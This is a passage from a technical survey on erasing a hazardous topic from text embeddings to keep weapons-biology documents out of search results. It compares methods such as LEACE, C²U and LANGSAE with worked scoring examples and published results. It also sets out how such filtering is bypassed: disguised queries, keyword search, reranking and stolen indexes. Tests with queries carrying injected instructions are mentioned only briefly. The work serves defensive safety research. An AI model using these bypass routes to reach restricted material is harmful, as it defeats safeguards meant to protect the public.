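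The bound also ignores distance, which is all a search engine uses. Suppose a library has four equally likely documents: a hazardous virus paper, a hazardous toxin paper, a vaccine paper and a tax guide. A perfect eraser could give the virus paper the same vector as the vaccine paper, and the toxin paper the same vector as the tax guide. It could also pair the virus paper with the tax guide and the toxin paper with the vaccine paper. Both versions keep one of the original two bits, which is the maximum, but the second would make search results absurd.

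The bound also does not specify which information survives. If every hazardous document is about virology and most harmless ones are not, a vector that reveals a document's field also reveals something about whether the document is hazardous. Perfect erasure would therefore have to remove some information about the field too.

Akbari and colleagues measured this effect on tweets by varying how strongly dialect correlated with sentiment. They ran Obliviator until accuracy on dialect fell to 55 percent. Accuracy on sentiment was still 74.5 percent when the two labels were unrelated, but it was 57.8 percent, not far above chance, when 80 percent of happy tweets and only 20 percent of sad ones were in one of the dialects.

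The same problem limits the guarantee for Simai and colleagues' autoencoder. They prove that it preserves as much as any eraser could if the decoder rebuilds every embedding perfectly and z is independent of the label, but they acknowledge that real training may not reach either condition. They also assume that the label is independent of everything else in the embedding.

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* includes the one test on a commercial retrieval encoder, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Its method removed religion from embeddings of online comments and leaked less than LEACE, INLP, FaRM or KRaM. It preserved about as much of the original embeddings as FaRM and KRaM, judging by how well a network could rebuild them. The study used the erased embeddings to predict how toxic the comments were, but did not test them in search.

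### Whether these methods suit a search index

An operator has to apply the eraser to every stored document and to queries that arrive later. The methods differ greatly in what this involves.

| Method | Length of the erased vector | Work for each new text |
|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD | Unchanged, or r numbers in compact form | One matrix multiplication |
| FaRM and KRaM | Set by the network's design | One pass through a network |
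| Simai and colleagues' autoencoder | Set by the network's design | One pass through a network |
| Obliviator | Changes during fitting | A series of networks and kernel calculations |
| MANCE++ | Unchanged | Up to 60 rounds, each with a neighbour lookup |

LEOPARD is the easiest to fit into a retrieval system. If P is its projection, then (Pq)·(Pd) = q·(Pd) for any query embedding q and document embedding d, so an operator who ranks by dot product can apply P to the stored document embeddings and leave the queries unchanged. The index also gets smaller, since r numbers are enough to store each document, where r is the rank of P.

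With Obliviator, erased and original vectors have different lengths, so the operator would have to rebuild the index and process every query the same way. The autoencoder's z has a similar problem, because its coordinates need not correspond to the original ones. The operator could fix this by running the decoder on every vector with the label set to "harmless". The decoded vectors would have the original length and contain no more information about the hazard than z does. Simai and colleagues use the decoder in much this way to change a concept, but nobody appears to have tried it for search.

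MANCE++ is the hardest to scale. Fitting and applying it to 12,000 texts took about eight minutes on an NVIDIA B200, a high-end data-centre processor. At that rate, a million documents would take about 11 hours and 100 million more than six weeks, though Avitan and colleagues expect better code to be several times faster. Each query would also need its own neighbour lookups while the user waits. These lookups use unedited embeddings, so the operator has to keep a set of them. A thief who stole those too would not need to attack the erased ones.

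Queries are usually much shorter than documents, and many encoders add an instruction to them, so query embeddings may lie in a different region from the document embeddings used for fitting. This is a further difficulty for all the methods that use neural networks, because a network can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data, whereas a projection applies the same transformation everywhere. MANCE has a related weakness, because its estimate of the local directions gets worse where few natural embeddings are nearby.

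Complete erasure would make the vectors independent of the label, so normalising them or rounding them to short codes couldn't make the label recoverable again. LEACE and methods that only approach independence don't guarantee this.

Most of these studies judge preservation by classification accuracy, which is a poor substitute for a search test. A classifier has to tell 28 professions apart, while a search engine has to find the right few documents among thousands on the same subject. Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiment on GloVe word embeddings comes closest to a search test. It measured how many of each word's neighbours stayed the same, and compared the similarity of word pairs with human ratings.

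| Method | Probe accuracy on gender (%) | Neighbours preserved | Agreement with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| LEACE | 96.3 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| LEACE then LEOPARD, 125 of 300 dimensions | 51.8 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| FaRM | 52.7 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 53.7 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Guessing or random neighbours | 50.0 | 0.50 | – |

Stronger erasure methods disturbed the neighbours much more than LEACE did. Of the three that reduced the probe to near-chance accuracy, LEOPARD disturbed them least. But "neighbours" here means the nearest half of the vocabulary, so this measure can't show whether erasure would change the top ten results.

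LEOPARD's projection can only bring vectors closer together, and it makes two documents identical if they differ only in the deleted dimensions. MANCE's steps are small, but 60 of them in one direction could move a document's embedding about six times the average distance to its neighbours. The embedding would still be among natural ones, but possibly those of unrelated documents.

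## Does erasing a topic stop hazardous documents from being found?

Erasing a topic usually doesn't stop hazardous documents from being found. It removes the part of a search score that comes from the query and the document sharing that topic, but a document that matches the query's details can still rank first. Without erasure, 94.7 percent of queries on a target topic in the closest published test had a document on that topic in the top five results. Applying LEACE to the queries lowered this to 85.6 percent, but it also made target documents appear more often in the results of unrelated queries. None of the topics in that test concerned weapons.

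### What erasure does to a score

Let u be a direction of length 1 that represents the topic, so that u·q is a query's component along it. Removing u from both a query q and a document d changes their score to

(q − (u·q)u) · (d − (u·d)u) = q·d − (u·q)(u·d)

The score falls by the product of the two components, so it falls a lot only if the query and the document both lie far along u. If one component is positive and the other negative, the score rises.

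Suppose a query and a hazardous document have a cosine of 0.80, and their components along the erased direction are 0.6 and 0.5. A benign document has a component of 0 and a cosine of 0.60 with the query. Erasure lowers the hazardous document's score by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, to 0.50, and leaves the benign document's score at 0.60. Renormalising then divides each score by the product of the query's and document's new lengths, which are 0.8 for the query, about 0.87 for the hazardous document and 1 for the benign one. The cosine becomes 0.72 for the hazardous document and 0.75 for the benign one, so the benign document now ranks first.

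Small changes to the example reverse this result. Each row below changes one number and leaves the others as they were.

| Change to the example | Hazardous document, before → after | Benign document, before → after | First after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.75 | Benign |
| Hazardous document matches the query better | 0.85 → 0.79 | 0.60 → 0.75 | Hazardous |
| Benign document matches the query less well | 0.80 → 0.72 | 0.55 → 0.69 | Hazardous |
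| Query's component is 0.2 instead of 0.6 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.60 → 0.61 | Hazardous |

The last row could describe someone who asks about a procedure without using the topic's usual vocabulary. Erasure then subtracts little, and the hazardous document's cosine similarity even rises slightly.

In the second and third rows, renormalisation changes which document ranks first. Without it, the benign document would score 0.05 higher in both cases. Projection shortens the hazardous document's vector, and dividing by the new length enlarges what is left. *SkillRep* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same effect in a search system for "skills", documents that tell AI agents how to carry out a task. Rescaling there gives the biggest boost to the documents whose vectors lost the most length.

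Without renormalisation, a hazardous document d stays ahead of another document b whenever

q·d − q·b > (u·q)(u·d − u·b)

The left side is the hazardous document's original lead. If b is also on the hazardous topic and has the same component as d, the right side is zero and their order can't change. Erasure can therefore move harmless documents above hazardous ones, but it does little to move the best hazardous document below other hazardous ones.

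### Average scores and top results

Linear guardedness doesn't guarantee that a search won't find hazardous documents, because it equalises only the average scores of hazardous and other documents, while a search returns the documents with the highest scores.

Suppose a library of 100,000 documents contains 100 hazardous ones, and the hazardous and harmless documents both have an average score of 0.10 for some query. One hazardous paper describes exactly the technique in the query and scores 0.70, while the other 99 average about 0.094. If the best harmless document scores 0.65, the hazardous paper still ranks first.

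LEACE mostly preserves the details that match a query to its answer. The best evidence comes from Fan and colleagues, who erased each document's language or source from every embedding in a collection. They then used one document in a pair to search for the other, such as a summary of the same court decision in another language. In one multilingual test, Recall@1 rose from 0.18 to 0.83 after erasure.

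That increase wouldn't carry over to a hazardous topic. The two summaries in a pair were on opposite sides of the erased label, so the product of their components was probably negative, and removing it raised their score. A hazardous query and its answer are on the same side, so their score falls. However, the embeddings still contained enough detail to pick out one particular document, and that should also be true for a hazardous topic.

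To improve search, Sun and colleagues project out a few directions that all the skill documents share, because these make the right and wrong documents look alike. With an encoder that had not been fine-tuned for the task, this was the most useful of the four additions they tested. A direction shared by all hazardous documents also doesn't help distinguish one from another, so erasing it might even make the right one easier to pick out.

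### Editing the query, the index or both

As with LEOPARD, any orthogonal projection gives the same dot products whether the operator edits the query, the index or both. Renormalising the edited documents affects the ranking, but renormalising the query doesn't, because it multiplies every score by the same number. In the second row of the table above, editing only the query would put the benign document first, by 0.55 to 0.60, while editing and renormalising the index puts the hazardous document first.

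LEACE is different because its projection is oblique. In the earlier two-number example, the hazardous documents average (1, 0), the harmless ones average (−1, 0), and LEACE sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). Take a query at (0.6, 0.8), which gives the two groups average scores of 0.6 and −0.6:

- If the operator edits only the index, every document becomes (x₂, x₂), and both groups average 0.
- If the operator edits both, the query becomes (0.8, 0.8), and both groups still average 0.
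- If the operator edits only the query, the documents keep their original means, and the averages become 0.8 and −0.8.

Editing only the query widened the gap between the groups. The guarantee in *LEACE* applies to the vectors the method has edited, so it does not cover the scores of unedited documents.

An operator who can't change the index can fix this by multiplying the query q by Pᵀ, where P is the LEACE matrix and Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped. Because q·(Pd) = (Pᵀq)·d for any document d, this gives the same ranking as erasing the topic from the index without renormalising. The constant that LEACE adds to each document doesn't affect the ranking, since it changes all the scores for a given query by the same amount. In the example, the query becomes (0, 1.4), and both groups average 0.

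Query editing is easy to adjust or switch off, and the operator doesn't have to rebuild the index. But it doesn't hide the topic from someone who steals the index, because the stored vectors still contain it.

### Pushing results away from the topic

Widdows (2003), in *Orthogonal Negation in Vector Spaces for Modelling Word-Meanings and Document Retrieval*, introduced a way to remove a topic from a query, for searchers who want to exclude one sense of a word, such as those looking for "suit" but not lawsuits. According to *Quantum Mathematics in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), removing the topic by projection cut the appearance of synonyms and neighbours of the unwanted word by up to 76 percent compared with a plain "not" operator.

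Those searchers wanted to exclude the topic, and the rest of their query matched other documents. In a hazardous query, the other words usually match the same hazardous document. Projection only removes the advantage that document gets from matching the topic; it doesn't penalize the document for covering it.

A stronger edit does count the topic against a document. *The Distracting Effect* (2025) gives a formula that covers both kinds. For a vector a of length 1, the edited query is

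q′ = q − λ(q·a)a

With λ = 1 this is ordinary projection, and with a larger λ it becomes a penalty. In the first example above, λ = 2 would lower the hazardous document's score from 0.80 to 0.20.

The penalty still depends on the query's component, so it is small for a disguised query. The search tool in *flexvec* (2026) instead subtracts the same multiple of each document's similarity to an unwanted concept for every query. With a multiple of 0.5, the hazardous document's score in the last row of the table would fall from 0.80 to 0.55, below the benign document's 0.60.

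Subtraction can also remove things the searcher wants. Krasakis, Yates and Kanoulas (2025), in *Constructing Set-Compositional and Negated Representations for First-Stage Ranking*, give the example of someone looking for birds of Colombia that don't live in Venezuela. Subtracting "birds of Venezuela" from "birds of Colombia" also cancels "birds". They avoid this by leaving the shared words alone, which they can do because each number in their vectors stands for a word, unlike the numbers in an ordinary dense embedding.

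### The C²U study

Duan and colleagues published the closest direct test in October 2026. Their method, C²U (compositional concept unlearning), edits each query and leaves the encoder and index unchanged. They compared it with ten other methods on five datasets.

| Dataset | Target to suppress | What other searches should still match | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv papers | Attacks on computer systems | Subject category | Titles or first sentences of abstracts |
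| Amazon reviews | Sentiment | Product category | Review titles |
| IMDB film reviews | Film genre | Sentiment | One template sentence |
| MNLI sentence pairs | Genre of the source text | Logical relation between the sentences | Second sentence of a pair |
| TOFU, facts about invented authors | Personal topic, such as family | Author | Questions |

The four encoders were all-MiniLM-L6-v2, bge-base-en-v1.5, e5-base-v2 and Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The team ran three trials for each combination of dataset and encoder. Each trial had an index of 100 target and 300 control documents, and used 100 target and 300 control queries.

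C²U edits a query in three steps:

1. It averages the embeddings of 20 example documents on the target topic and, separately, those of a set of control examples. The difference between the averages gives the topic's direction, after an adjustment that gives less weight to numbers that tend to be large in the control examples.
2. It measures how much closer the query is to the target average than to the control average. This sets a gate, which is 0 for anything up to the median control example and rises to 1 at the 95th percentile.
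3. It rotates the query away from the topic by 0.3 radians times the gate value, up to a limit of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees.

The method also passes the direction through a learned dictionary of other directions, but in the chosen configuration this gives back the same direction.

Limiting the rotation keeps the side effects small but also limits the protection. A rotation of 0.2 radians can't change any document's score by more than about 0.20, so a hazardous document that leads the next one by more than 0.40 will stay first. The gate also isn't very selective, since it edited 71.5 percent of control queries as well as 94.7 percent of target queries.

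The next table gives the average results in percentage points. A query counts as a hit for target Hit@5 if its top five results include any target document. Target exposure is the same measure on control queries. Control loss is the drop in the share of control queries with a document with the right control label in the top five, so a negative loss is an improvement.

| Method | Fall in target Hit@5 | Control loss | Change in target exposure |
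|---|---|---|---|
| C²U | 4.3 | −0.7 | −5.7 |
| LEACE | 9.1 | 0.3 | +6.4 |
| INLP | 5.7 | 2.2 | +11.9 |
| RAG Embedder Control (linear map that reverses a bias towards the target) | 48.1 | 1.0 | −17.5 |
| DARE-GRL (small network trained to defeat a topic classifier) | 25.2 | 29.2 | +36.3 |
| PISCES (masks directions close to the target average) | 0.3 | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| CURE (projection, which a safeguard switched off) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
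| Delta-Edit (almost no edit) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random noise | 1.1 | 2.1 | +7.4 |
| Filter-and-Refill (uses document labels) | 10.8 | −1.1 | −8.3 |
| Rank-Router (uses document labels) | 4.7 | −0.7 | −6.1 |

Hit@5 is a demanding test of suppression here because a quarter of the indexed documents are on the target topic. Five documents picked at random would include at least one of them about 76 percent of the time. A search unaffected by the topic would score near that level, and LEACE lowered Hit@5 about halfway to it from 94.7 percent. In a real library, where perhaps one document in a thousand is hazardous, such a search would rarely return one by chance, so the drop in this study is a poor guide to what a library operator would see.

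The averages also hide large differences between datasets.

| Dataset | Target Hit@5 before (%) | Fall: C²U | Fall: LEACE | Fall: INLP | Exposure: C²U | Exposure: LEACE | Exposure: INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 96.8 | 6.3 | 36.6 | 12.2 | −12.4 | −0.8 | +18.9 |
| ArXiv | 97.8 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 5.9 | −7.6 | +16.2 | +8.9 |
| IMDB | 100.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +8.3 | +16.7 |
| MNLI | 94.6 | 3.4 | 1.3 | 4.0 | −6.0 | +7.9 | +5.8 |
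| TOFU | 84.4 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 6.4 | −2.1 | +0.6 | +9.0 |

About 80 percent of LEACE's average effect comes from the Amazon data, where the target was sentiment. On the ArXiv papers about system attacks, the study's closest match to a hazardous topic, LEACE lowered Hit@5 by one point and raised target exposure by 16. It cut the attack papers' share of the top five results by 14.8 points, but at least one nearly always remained.

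Results also varied by encoder. On Amazon, LEACE's effect ranged from 14 points with MiniLM to 63 with bge, and C²U's ranged from 2 points with bge to 14 with e5.

Erasure mostly caused small losses on control searches. C²U caused no average loss on any dataset, and LEACE's largest loss was 2.2 points, on ArXiv. INLP lost 5.0 points on ArXiv and 6.5 on TOFU. But a control search counted as successful if it returned any document with the right label, such as any book review for a query about a book. These results are therefore weak evidence that searchers would still find the particular document they needed.

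Target exposure probably rises because LEACE moves the average of each class to the overall mean. When an operator edits only the queries, the average harmless query moves towards the target documents, which stay where they were. It moves a quarter of the way to the target average if a quarter of the texts used for fitting are on the topic, but barely moves if only one in a thousand is. An operator who fits LEACE on a library's real proportions might therefore see much less of this effect. C²U avoids the problem because it only rotates queries away from the topic.

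RAG Embedder Control suppressed the target far more than C²U did. It reduced average Hit@5 to 46.6 percent, well below the level of an indifferent search, so it must have steered queries away from the topic. On the system-attack papers, Hit@5 fell by 69.5 points and exposure by 21.0, with a control loss of 5.6 points. The method looks more promising than C²U for an operator who mainly wants to keep documents out of results, although it raised exposure by 25 points on IMDB and needed 400 labelled examples per trial. Duan and colleagues adapted the method for this test, so the result may not reflect the original.

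The two methods that use document labels show what extra information can do, but neither is an upper limit. Filter-and-Refill must have let many target documents through, because a filter that caught them all would bring Hit@5 to zero.

Duan and colleagues repeated the tests with queries that contained injected instructions or strings of noise. C²U, LEACE and INLP all reduced the share of target documents in the top five across all 15 combinations of dataset and query type, including ordinary queries. But in 13 of the 15, LEACE and INLP increased how often control queries brought target documents into the text passed to a chatbot. C²U never increased how often this happened.

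C²U can also suppress several topics at once by giving each its own gate and dividing one limited rotation among them. In a test on four ArXiv subjects, including number theory and software engineering, Hit@5 for the least suppressed subject fell by 4.1 points more than with a single averaged direction. A version with two subjects failed at validation.

According to the paper, C²U only reduces exposure, since target Hit@5 stayed near 90 percent. The tests used five English datasets with small indexes, and the IMDB trials had only one distinct target query and one distinct control query. The ArXiv control queries came from the whole collection instead of closely related categories, which probably made them easier to protect. The tests also didn't include attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it.

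The evidence is even weaker for weapons biology. The system-attack label came from keywords such as "attack" and "malware" in abstracts, so it identifies a subject area rather than dangerous content. Each index held only 400 documents. The study shows that query-side LEACE can leave a topic easy to find, but its results can't be used to predict how often someone would find a particular hazardous protocol in a large scientific library.

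### Nonlinear scorers and keyword search

LEACE equalises average scores only when the score is a linear function of the document's embedding. *Hypencoder Revisited* (Eichholtz, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the Hypencoder, which replaces the dot product with a small neural network. A larger model generates the network's weights from the query, and the network then scores each document's embedding. If hazardous documents still form a tight cluster after erasure, such a network could give high scores to everything in that cluster. Nobody appears to have tested this on erased embeddings.

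Eichholtz and colleagues found that the Hypencoder retrieved better than a similarly trained dense retriever on standard benchmarks, but ordinary vector search was faster. The cross-encoder, a more common nonlinear scorer, processes the query and the document's text together. It is too slow to run on a whole library, so search systems use it to reorder a shortlist. Since it doesn't use the embeddings, erasure affects only which documents reach the shortlist. If erasure moves a hazardous paper from first place to fortieth on a shortlist of 100, the cross-encoder can return it to first.

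Keyword search is an even simpler way around erasure. Many systems run BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, alongside the dense retriever. Sun and colleagues combine the two by converting each score to standard deviations above its shortlist's average, then adding 0.3 times the keyword score to the dense score.

Suppose erasure lowers a hazardous paper's dense score from 2 to 1, but the paper shares several rare technical terms with the query and has a keyword score of 4. If keyword scores are weighted by 0.3, its total is 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2, so it still ranks above a benign paper with a dense score of 1.5 and a keyword score of 0.

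BM25 keyword search alone had a Recall@10 of 69.4 percent on a collection of 26,262 agent skills, compared with 68.6 percent for the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B without fine-tuning. Keyword search may work even better for queries about hazardous biology that name a specific organism, gene or reagent. An operator who runs both keyword and embedding search would therefore have to restrict the keyword index as well.

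## What does erasure do to searches on unrelated subjects?

Erasing one topic usually does very little to searches on unrelated subjects, such as tax law when the topic is weapons biology. LEACE removes only one of an embedding's hundreds of directions for a yes-or-no topic. In the best available test, erasers fitted to one set of texts never lowered nDCG@10 by 0.01 or more on tasks that used other texts. Edits that remove much more of the embedding can ruin a search engine. All the erasure tests below removed information about language or document source, so they are only indirect evidence about hazardous topics.

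### The expected change in a score

The squared components of a length-1 embedding along perpendicular axes sum to 1, so in 768 dimensions a random embedding has an average squared component of 1/768, or about 0.0013, along any direction u. Projecting out u subtracts (u·q)(u·d) from the score between query q and document d. For a random query and a random document, this product averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/768. In 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation falls to about 0.00024.

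A relevant document resembles the query, so their components along an erased direction tend to have the same sign, and removing them lowers the score. The average loss is s/768, where s is the cosine. A document that scores 0.70 loses about 0.0009, give or take 0.0016. Removing k directions multiplies the random variation by √k, so even the seven directions needed for three overlapping topics change a typical score by about 0.003. Two documents swap ranks only if their scores were almost equal, and these swaps improve the ranking about as often as they worsen it.

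The estimate can be far too low because real embeddings aren't random. Their average squared components must add up to 1 but can be unequal. If the average for the erased direction is 0.1, erasing it changes a typical score by about 0.1, which is 77 times the estimate and easily enough to reorder results.

Part of this may be harmless. Many encoders place their embeddings in a narrow cone, so all texts have a large component along the same average direction. Removing a component that every document shares lowers all the scores for a given query by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change unless the operator renormalises. The damage depends on the variance among documents along the erased direction.

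A rare topic doesn't create a strong direction by itself. A topic contributes p(1 − p)|δ|² to the variance along its own direction, where p is the share of documents on the topic and |δ| is the distance between the class means. If |δ| is 0.5, two languages that split a collection evenly contribute 0.0625, while a topic that covers one document in a thousand contributes 0.00025, which is less than 1/768.

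The erased direction can, however, be one along which ordinary documents already differ. An eraser fitted on hazardous papers and news stories removes biology in general, and a whole library may vary a lot along that direction. The operator can check for this by measuring how far the eraser moves a sample of ordinary documents.

Erasing even a strong direction may have little effect on searches on a distant subject. Suppose a tax query and all the tax documents have a component of −0.1 along the erased direction, and biology papers have 0.4. Erasure lowers every tax document's score by 0.01, so their order doesn't change. It raises the biology papers' scores by 0.04, but if they started at 0.1 and the best tax documents at 0.6, the best tax documents still rank well above them. Results for a vague query are more likely to change, because no document scores far above the others.

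### Deleting numbers at random

To tell whether an eraser does unusual damage, a tester needs to know how much a careless edit does. Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025), in *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, deleted half of the numbers in each embedding and repeated 14 standard retrieval tests. They also tried using principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the half of the directions with the greatest variance. The table gives the percentage of the original nDCG@10 that remained.

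| Encoder | Random half deleted | Top half of PCA directions kept |
|---|---|---|
| E5-Mistral (smaller test sets) | 99.6 | 100.6 |
| MPNet | 97.7 | 99.4 |
| E5-large | 95.9 | 90.6 |
| Sentence-T5 | 95.9 | 100.2 |
| Paraphrase-MiniLM | 94.6 | 99.3 |
| Contriever | 87.3 | 77.3 |

In the idealised picture, deleting half of an embedding's 768 numbers and renormalising changes the cosine between two unrelated texts by about 1/√768, or 0.036. That is about 28 times the effect of removing one direction, yet most encoders lost less than 6 percent of their retrieval performance. Deleting a single number changed the average nDCG@10 by less than 0.01 for every encoder. Many of these deletions raised the score, including 595 of the 768 for MPNet, though some of these gains are probably noise because the changes are so small.

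Takeshita and colleagues also looked for "outlier" numbers, which are unusually large or small in the average query embedding. For five of the six encoders, deleting the outliers was no worse than deleting as many other numbers. For E5-Mistral, deleting the outliers was better, with an nDCG@10 of 0.651 against 0.626. This fits the argument above, since a number that stands out in the average mostly reflects something the texts share.

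The same experiment is less reassuring about stronger, nonlinear erasure. When Takeshita and colleagues cut dimensions from the end of each embedding, five of the six encoders kept at least 80 percent of their performance only until about 80 percent of the dimensions were gone. LEOPARD had to delete about 600 of 768 dimensions, or 78 percent, to hide gender from a nonlinear probe, so an eraser like it could reduce the quality of unrelated searches by as much as a fifth.

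Most erasure studies report classification accuracy, which would largely fail to show a loss in retrieval on unrelated subjects. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) compressed embeddings from five models and found that, of the four kinds of task it tested, retrieval generally suffered most. With gte-Qwen2, classification scores held nearly steady down to 256 dimensions, while retrieval scores had already fallen at 1,024. The loss can still be small for large models. In one case reported in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025), keeping 512 dimensions, about 14 percent of the original, lowered retrieval scores by only 1.5 points.

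### Erasing source and language

Fan and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether an eraser harms unrelated searches. In their main experiments, they used one document of a pair to search for the other. The table shows Recall@1 before and after LEACE removed the source or language label, for four of their ten encoders, which range from 22.7 to 560 million parameters.

| Encoder | German–Italian court summaries | LexisNexis–Wikipedia case summaries | English–foreign news |
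|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.003 → 0.023 | 0.231 → 0.313 | 0.150 → 0.277 |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.006 → 0.048 | 0.259 → 0.337 | 0.262 → 0.347 |
| Nomic-v2 | 0.600 → 0.765 | 0.254 → 0.384 | 0.637 → 0.651 |
| E5-large | 0.175 → 0.826 | 0.209 → 0.381 | 0.436 → 0.592 |

The gains tended to be larger where the strongest direction in the embeddings accounted for more of the variance (a correlation of 0.79). In these collections, that direction often corresponded to language or source. Removing it improved scores a great deal because the language a court decision is written in has nothing to do with which decision it is.

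Fan and colleagues tested unrelated searches with two encoders, MiniLM and E5-base-v2, and two erasers. One eraser removed the difference between congressional bills and newspaper articles, and the other removed the difference between LexisNexis and Wikipedia summaries. They applied both, without refitting, to five legal and two news retrieval tasks from MTEB, a standard collection of embedding benchmarks. Across the 28 comparisons, nDCG@10 fell by at most 0.009 and rose by at most 0.021, and the average change was almost exactly zero. Scores also barely changed on eight tests of whether embeddings agree with human ratings of sentence similarity.

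This resembles a library fitting an eraser on hazardous papers and applying it to every search. The results also agree with Duan and colleagues' test of topic erasure, in which LEACE lowered scores on control searches by 0.3 points on average. But each eraser removed only one direction, and both encoders are small by current standards.

A hazardous topic also differs from source and language in being part of what a text means, whereas those are nuisances for most searches. This difference shouldn't matter much for a search on a distant subject, because nearly all the plausible answers are off the hazardous topic and the topic label doesn't help to choose between them. But the large gains in the table won't carry over, because information about weapons biology doesn't interfere with matching a tax query to its answer.

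### Removing the strongest direction

Fan and colleagues also tried removing the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, instead of using LEACE. This method needs no labels. It sometimes worked as well as LEACE on the court-case summaries, but it severely damaged retrieval on the unrelated legal tasks. The table gives nDCG@10 for MiniLM, with both edits fitted to bills and newspaper articles.

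| Task | Original | LEACE | First component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian case documents | 0.197 | 0.197 | 0.039 |
| Indian statutes | 0.205 | 0.196 | 0.082 |
| Consumer contracts | 0.656 | 0.659 | 0.018 |
| Corporate lobbying | 0.864 | 0.865 | 0.012 |
| Legal summaries | 0.590 | 0.591 | 0.011 |

Scores near 0.01 mean that the right document was almost never in the top ten. It is hard to believe that erasing one badly chosen direction could harm search this much, because the edit leaves 383 of MiniLM's 384 dimensions unchanged.

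Later work found no such collapse. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, removed the first component from E5-small embeddings and tested on documents they had not used for fitting. On average across five collections, the edited embeddings did better than the originals at retrieval and similar tasks. In another study, described below, removing several leading components from E5-large left average search quality about the same. The 2025 result seems more likely to reflect a problem in how the test applied the component than a real collapse, though an operator should still be wary of erasing a strong direction.

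Kiepura and colleagues also found that hiding a label more thoroughly doesn't reliably improve search. They tested two erasers on Supreme Court summaries from three sources, one using the true source labels and the other using groups found by a clustering algorithm. A linear probe could still identify the source with an AUROC of 0.615 after the first and 0.699 after the second, but Recall@10 was nearly the same, at 0.800 and 0.787. An operator therefore can't infer search quality from a leakage test, or leakage from search quality.

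### Language erasure with ordinary queries

Most of the large gains above came from using one document to search for another. Fan and colleagues suggest that erasure may work less well for short queries, because earlier results on them were mixed. Those results come from *Language Concept Erasure for Language-invariant Dense Retrieval* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which applied LEACE to three multilingual retrievers.

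One benchmark, CLEF, has English queries and 241,000 documents in French, German and Italian. The other, LAReQA, has every question and answer in 11 languages. The table gives nDCG@10 in percent. The second column shows how accurately, before any erasure, a linear probe could identify which of 16 languages a text was in.

| Retriever | Probe accuracy | CLEF: original → LEACE | LAReQA: original → LEACE |
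|---|---|---|---|
| mDPR | 97.9 | 34.6 → 34.6 | 31.7 → 38.7 |
| mContriever | 98.0 | 46.1 → 48.8 | 37.3 → 44.2 |
| LaBSE | 81.6 | 44.2 → 44.6 | 64.0 → 62.0 |

LEACE helped most on LAReQA with the two retrievers that encoded language most clearly. LaBSE, which had already learned from millions of translated sentence pairs, lost two points there. On CLEF, mDPR also fell from 20.2 to 18.9 in mean average precision, which takes the whole ranking into account.

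An earlier study shows the same pattern. In *A Simple and Effective Method To Eliminate the Self Language Bias*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2021) nearly doubled some models' mean average precision on LAReQA by removing language information, but those models matched languages poorly to begin with.

LaBSE is probably the best guide to erasing a hazardous topic, because the erased label was doing relatively little harm and removing it could help less. A loss of two points is small but larger than any loss in the MTEB tests. Erasing many languages also removes more directions than erasing one topic.

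Huang and colleagues used LANCER, which builds erasure into the encoder's training. It adds a second term to the usual retrieval loss, equal to the average absolute correlation between each number in the embedding and each language label. LANCER beat LEACE for all three retrievers on both benchmarks.

It also improved searches where the query and all the documents are in the same language, so the erased language label can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Averaged over 18 languages, nDCG@10 rose from 41.8 to 47.5 for mDPR, from 37.8 to 50.1 for mContriever and from 45.6 to 48.1 for LaBSE. So erasure during training doesn't have to harm searches that don't use the label. A small neural network could still recover the language afterwards.

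### Erasing features instead of directions

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, remove language with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few thousand features from a much larger dictionary. Theirs turns the 1,024 numbers of an E5-large embedding into 262,144 possible features, of which at most 4,096 are active for any text. The method has three steps:

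1. It counts how often each feature is active in texts of each language.
2. For a text in a given language, it sets to zero the features that are active in at least 99.9 percent of that language's texts and rarer elsewhere, along with any that pass this threshold in several languages.
3. It converts the remaining features back into an ordinary embedding.

The team tested unrelated searches on two question-answering datasets, Belebele, with documents in ten languages, and XQuAD, with documents in six. Each query had one correct passage in every language. The scores are nDCG@20, which counts the first 20 results instead of the first ten.

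| Edit to E5-large embeddings | Belebele | XQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.536 | 0.714 |
| Leading principal components removed | 0.539 | 0.716 |
| Autoencoder, no features removed | 0.541 | 0.720 |
| LANGSAE, threshold 99.9 percent | 0.653 | 0.861 |
| LANGSAE, threshold 99.7 percent | 0.482 | 0.737 |
| LANGSAE, threshold 99.5 percent | 0.087 | 0.204 |

LANGSAE produces large gains at the right threshold, and passing embeddings through the autoencoder does no harm by itself. With a different encoder, jina-embeddings-v3, LANGSAE raised the score only from 0.540 to 0.543 on Belebele and from 0.741 to 0.756 on XQuAD.

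The last two rows are the clearest example here of erasure breaking search. Lowering the threshold by 0.4 percentage points removes many more features, including ones that encode meaning in nearly all texts. LEACE avoids this risk because the number of labels limits how many directions it can remove.

LANGSAE would be awkward to adapt to a hazardous topic. It requires each text's language to be identified before editing, so an operator would need a topic label for every document and query. A probe could supply the labels, but it would make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged an ordinary document, that document would lose features that a matching query still had, and could drop out of the results for an unrelated search. Features active in almost all hazardous papers would also include many common to biology, or to English.

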